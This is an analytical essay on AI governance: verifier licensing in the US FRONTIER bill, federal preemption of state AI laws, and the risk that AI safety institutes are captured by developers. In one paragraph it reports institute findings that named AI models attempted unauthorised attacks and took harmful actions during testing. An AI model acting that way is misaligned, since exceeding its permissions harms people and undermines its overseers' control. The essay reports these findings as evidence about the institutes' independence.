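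The required outcome is the least developed part of the bill. Hadfield and Clark's scheme works best when the government can count something, such as crashes. FRONTIER instead requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring benefits worth $10 billion but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion passes if the chance of disaster is below 1%. Two verifiers could estimate that chance at 0.5% and 2% and reach opposite decisions, and nobody can measure which estimate is right. Regulations could narrow the range of acceptable methods, but probably not enough to settle a difference like this.

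### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Developers would choose their verifiers, so the verifiers would have the same reason to be lenient that Europe's notified bodies have. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told readers of Anthropic's draft to expect "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

This has happened in other licensed markets. In New York, drivers choose among private garages that the state licenses to test exhaust emissions. In a 2013 study of 28 million such tests, Victor Bennett and three colleagues found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer after failing the car. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers likewise chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Moody's, which was registered with the government, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities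 it had given its top rating in 2006.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a lenient verifier risks its whole business. FRONTIER requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. This gives verifiers a reason to put their warnings in writing. The threat of revocation is weaker when failures are rare, because a verifier could be careless for ten years before a catastrophe exposed it. The under secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only two or three verifiers.

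Verifiers would have few customers, which makes the pressure worse. A New York garage can afford to lose one driver's business, but fewer than ten companies are likely to be large enough to need a verifier under FRONTIER. If three verifiers shared six developers equally, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income from this work.

The FRONTIER bill lets the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. Repeat measurements were part of a reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. But these checks need expert staff, and the bill collects fees from developers only for the register of companies, not for supervising verifiers.

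FRONTIER would also remove one of the usual penalties for careless work by licensed verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work or be unable to buy insurance, since one claim could bankrupt them. But the bill could have limited that risk by capping damages instead of excusing negligence.

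Licensed verifiers would still be an improvement on the accord's auditors, who need no public approval and have no duty to report to the government. The objection is hard to answer fully while developers choose their own verifiers, but Congress could have the under secretary assign one to each company. Verifiers could still compete if those that found more genuine problems got more work. FRONTIER would instead have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers are independent, which would help Congress notice if verifiers were competing to be lenient but would not prevent it.

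### What a federal law would leave to the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that committed his administration to opposing state AI laws. An order cannot repeal those laws, and only a court or an act of Congress can stop a state from enforcing them, so California and New York have kept theirs. Legisletter's *GUARDRAILS Act* describes a bill from Senator Schatz that would cancel the order.

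The June discussion draft behind FRONTIER would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The bill's preemption has no end date but covers less. States could not impose new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. They could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, set conditions for their own purchases and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. SB 53's whistleblower protection might also survive, because it is not among the obligations the bill bars.

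California's Office of Emergency Services would stop receiving incident reports and regular risk summaries. New York's office would lose most of its purpose soon after opening. The word "new" gives the states some basis to argue that existing duties survive, but Hashim expects both laws to fall, along with SB 315 in Illinois.

State attorneys general would do better than the offices, because they could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers under the federal law, which has higher penalties. But if the US attorney general sued the same company over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop. An administration friendly to the company could use this to take over a strong case and settle it for little money.

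The override could also take effect before the federal rules that would replace the state laws. FRONTIER does not delay the override, so if the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states would lose their powers that day. The under secretary would have until late August to set up a channel for incident reports, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one was licensed, so probably not before late 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that overriding state laws before evaluation methods and certified assessors exist could leave such a gap. Congress could close it by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

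Companies can fairly complain that one incident can require reports to two state offices with different deadlines and definitions. A single federal report could solve this without stopping states from adding stronger rules. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), more than a dozen groups asked for a federal law of that kind. They also asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

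### The Congress that meets in January

Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 expire, so the sponsors of FRONTIER and the Schatz–Warner bill will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's top Democrat has published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cruz can still object to unanimous consent, but Democratic leaders can schedule an ordinary debate and vote.

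Democrats will need Republican help to pass a law, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and overturning a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump was still opposed to regulation in September. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill he wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill, or offer an override of state law in exchange for a regulator with real powers. Developers may find that exchange more attractive as more states pass their own laws, and Democrats can now refuse any override that doesn't include such a regulator.

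## Public bodies' dependence on developers for access, staff and knowledge

Besides legal powers, a public body needs people who understand frontier models, computing power to test them, and honest information about how they work. Developers have most of all three. Critics therefore warn of regulatory capture, though it is hard to prove.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process or result in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. The two Harvard professors think people diagnose it far too readily. If neighbours heard a father and son arguing days before the father's murder, detectives would want to question the son, but the argument would not be enough to convict him. Carpenter and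 Moss ask anyone alleging capture to show three things:

1. what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for someone to dispute
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

A meeting between an official and a company is not enough, and neither is a rule that happens to make a company richer.

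Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if it would be better to scrap the regulation or start again. An institute that softened some of its reports but still warned ministers about dangerous models would be weakly captured, and closing it would leave the public worse off. Capture can also mean that rules are too loose or that nobody enforces them, which they call corrosive capture.

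The public interest is the hardest of the three to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that laws passed by elected representatives could serve as the measure. The AI Office can be judged against the AI Act, but AISI and CAISI have no statute. The nearest substitute is the purpose their governments announced for them, which ministers can change at any time.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard for identifying capture may miss some real cases, because evidence of intent is hard to find. It is especially hard to find for AI institutes, since their access agreements with companies are mostly secret. The standard is right for accusing an institute of capture, but too strict for deciding whether to take precautions, which should be in place before any capture occurs.

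Influence can take three forms. Suppose an institute wrongly reports that a model's safeguards are adequate. The tester may be hoping for a job at the company, which is material influence. She may have relied on the company's account of which attacks its staff had tried, which is informational influence and can mislead even an honest official. Or she may have worked among AI developers for so long that she shares their view of which risks are worth taking, which James Kwak, in a chapter of the same book, calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. Carpenter and Moss count a shared outlook as capture only if companies deliberately fostered it for their own benefit and the public suffered.

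### Two days of spending

AISI reports that it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million in October. CAISI gets $10 million a year. The AI Office has no budget of its own, and its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

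OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to figures that The Information obtained. That was about $37 million a day. At that rate, AISI's annual budget would last a little over two days and CAISI's less than seven hours. OpenAI probably spends much more now.

The comparison exaggerates the problem, because testing a model costs far less than building one. But the gap still affects whom a public body can hire and how thoroughly it can test. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. Anthropic has advertised research jobs in London at more than £200,000, excluding shares, so AISI has to attract people in other ways. Irving explains in *Why I joined AISI* that he left industry for government because he thought coordination was important and under-resourced. Such people may stay for the same reason,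 but a developer can offer them a large pay rise at any time.

A tester who cannot afford enough computing power may underestimate a model's abilities. Suppose one serious attempt at a hacking task costs $1,000. A hundred attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost $10 million, which is CAISI's entire annual budget. To spend less, an institute could run fewer attempts or accept free use of the model from its developer.

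A public body with more money can have more people testing at once, though it cannot extend a testing period that the developer controls. If each of four risks takes five people four weeks to test, a team of 20 can test all four in four weeks, while a team of five needs 16. By then the company may have released the model and started on the next one.

### AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind

Google told TIME that it shared its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March 2025. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A committee of MPs had already found in 2024 that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

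Less than four months after the letter, the company and the government signed a new agreement. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It also promises that the two sides will share more information about what the models can do, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The agreement lasts 36 months and is not legally binding.

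A separate research agreement covers joint projects. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write that Google DeepMind will share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two organisations will publish together. They list three subjects: how to monitor a model's written reasoning, whether models can harm people's well-being while following instructions correctly, and how AI affects the economy. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions only monitoring and the economy among the initial subjects.

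Through its partnership with Google DeepMind, AISI's staff can learn how a developer monitors its models, which they could not learn from a public subscription, and can use that knowledge when they test other companies' models. AISI therefore depends less on what developers choose to tell it. The partnership also gives Google DeepMind some say over what AISI studies, and a company would naturally prefer a joint paper on monitoring to one on whether it should have delayed its latest model.

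The memorandum's other sections create a different difficulty because they cover possible government use of Gemini. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and the company will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The same secretary of state signed for both the products and the safety work. If AISI found a serious fault in Gemini, the finding would embarrass a government that was preparing to put Gemini in schools. The memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competitions for contracts, which protects Google's competitors but does not protect AISI's testers.

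The access clause also leaves the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro unresolved. "Priority" access does not have to come before release, and the memorandum sets no minimum testing period and does not require either side to publish a bad result. If Google again gave AISI a model late, it could reasonably say it had kept to the agreement.

The agreement shows that AISI has contact with Google and depends on it, but none of this shows that Google has captured AISI. No known AISI finding became milder because of the agreement. AISI has continued to publish discouraging work on monitoring, one of the shared subjects, including a May 2026 post that it lists as *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* But as long as AISI withholds some developers' names, as it did in its December study, outsiders cannot fully check whether it treats its research partners more gently than other developers.

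The Treasury's October plan includes £100 million for a public AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will also contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, though the credits cost the companies less than their face value. Testing the companies' models is not the lab's main job, so its conflict of interest is smaller than AISI's would be. But ministers who wanted to fine or restrict either company would have to consider the support the lab might lose.

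### People who change sides

Several of AISI's senior staff came from developers. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team, Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, worked at Google DeepMind. AISI could hardly have built its tests so quickly without them. Other leaders came from government and academia. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Arvind Raman, CAISI's acting director, was an engineering dean at Purdue University, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

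A past job at a developer can also count against someone. Collin Burns's time at Anthropic reportedly counted against him when he lost his post at CAISI. A Commerce Department official said the department had chosen a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

The best-documented moves in the other direction all lead to Anthropic:

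- Elizabeth Kelly ran the US institute when it agreed to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as Insurance Journal (2025) recounts. She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.
- Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, became a paid senior adviser. Liam Booth-Smith, his chief of staff, joined the company's external affairs team.
- Matt Clifford, who wrote the UK's AI action plan and advised the prime minister on AI, became managing director for international affairs in September 2026.
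- Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, became a trustee of the company in January 2026 and later joined its staff, Anthropic announced. He had also written a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, on how agencies limit industry influence.

Nothing public suggests that any of them favoured Anthropic while in office, and Kelly's institute signed with OpenAI at the same time. But officials who see where their predecessors went may be more careful not to offend a possible employer. Former officials also take their contacts with them. An openDemocracy essay argues that British start-ups must now compete for contracts with a lobbyist who has every senior politician's phone number. That is a fair complaint about access, but the essay doesn't identify a decision that changed, as Carpenter and Moss's standard requires.

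### What the conflict rules cover

In Britain, former ministers and senior officials must ask for advice before taking an outside job. *Business Appointment Application* (2025) contains the advice that the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) gave Sunak. The standard conditions bar a former minister from using privileged information and from lobbying the government for a new employer for two years after leaving office (until July 2026 in Sunak's case). In its letter on Booth-Smith, published on the UK government's website, the committee warned that he might seem to offer Anthropic unfair access and influence. The committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government abolished it in October 2025 and divided its work between two other bodies.

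US conflict-of-interest rules carry criminal penalties. Officials may not work on matters that affect their own finances. After they leave, they may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they handled, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. But the rules still allow them to join the company and advise colleagues behind the scenes. In the EU, the Commission normally bars former senior officials from lobbying their old colleagues for a year.

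Clifford's case tested such rules. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while working for Anthropic. An MP called this a "clear conflict of interest", The Stack reported. Anthropic replied that he would withdraw from any matter involving the company, and that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to the arrangement (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). He announced his resignation five days after taking the job (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*), saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The formal review had approved the arrangement, and public criticism ended it. Such criticism probably won't be an effective check on testers who are unknown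 to journalists.

### Evidence for and against capture

Of all the cases, the EU code of practice comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Its drafters dropped the compulsory assessment of discrimination after Google and Microsoft asked for this. The companies acted deliberately and the policy then changed, but that doesn't prove their request caused the change. If this was capture, it was weak, because the rest of the code still binds its signatories to much more than they had to do before.

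Political control is a more likely explanation for CAISI's reported halt in publishing than a request from developers. The halt looks like another shift towards developers' interests, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models too, and American developers had no obvious reason to want that.

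AISI has the best record of publishing findings that developers would not welcome. It has reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the harmful actions in an accident during AISI's own testing. Both companies later gave it access to newer models with safeguards off. However, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI less than a month after the institute disclosed the accident. American pressure is a likelier reason than retaliation, but under a voluntary system a company can retaliate without admitting it.

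On 30 November 2026 AISI published a warning to the prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter is weaker evidence of independence than the findings on named models, because developers' own leaders often issue similar warnings.

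Burnham relied on AISI but also questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about their companies' research that weekend, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A prime minister should talk to them, but they can describe unreleased work that he cannot check himself. AISI is valuable because it can tell him which of their claims its own tests support.

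### Remedies

| Remedy | Form of influence it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed funding for several years | Material | Developers can still pay staff more |
| A levy on developers | Material | Companies may demand faster or easier reviews in return |
| Cooling-off periods | Material | They discourage experts from joining |
| A duty to publish | Informational | Companies may share less voluntarily |
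| A legal right of access | Informational | It does not supply the skill to use what testers find |

Fixed funding would let an institute buy its own computing power instead of relying on credits, and would help protect it from ministers who dislike its findings. Making the institute an arm's-length body with its own board would add to that protection. The Tony Blair Institute cites press reports that the British government once planned to do this with AISI. In October 2025, when a peer asked about giving AISI binding functions, the minister told Parliament that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them.

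A levy of 0.1% on a developer's sales of $40 billion would raise $40 million, four times CAISI's budget. The EU already charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to supervise them, but the AI Act created no such fee for model developers. A known danger of levies is that the regulator may promise quick reviews in return. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return reviews drugs to deadlines. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, though the FDA disputed their data. A levy for AI should therefore be compulsory, with a rate fixed by law and no promise of a quick review.

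A two-year cooling-off period would lead many good candidates to refuse the job, because AI changes so fast that a tester barred from the industry for that long would lose much of her market value. A shorter ban on working for any company whose models she had tested would be easier to accept, especially if the government paid her salary during it. New recruits could sell any shares in their former employer and stay out of tests of its models.

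A duty to publish and a right of access work best together, because without the right, companies could avoid bad publicity by withholding their models. Publication would also show the public whether testers had used their access well. The duty could allow a delay while a company fixed a dangerous flaw, and let testers leave out details that would help an attacker. The AI Office already has the right of access, but it also needs staff who know what to ask for. By November it was still asking developers how many incidents there had been.

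These remedies do little about a shared outlook. Hiring from intelligence agencies, hospitals and universities as well as from developers would help, and so would paying outsiders to challenge an institute's conclusions before it publishes them. American insurance regulators do something similar by funding consumer representatives to attend their meetings, an arrangement that Daniel Schwarcz examines in Carpenter and Moss's book. An AI institute could give that role to a hospital's security chief, who would have to deal with an attack if the testers were wrong.
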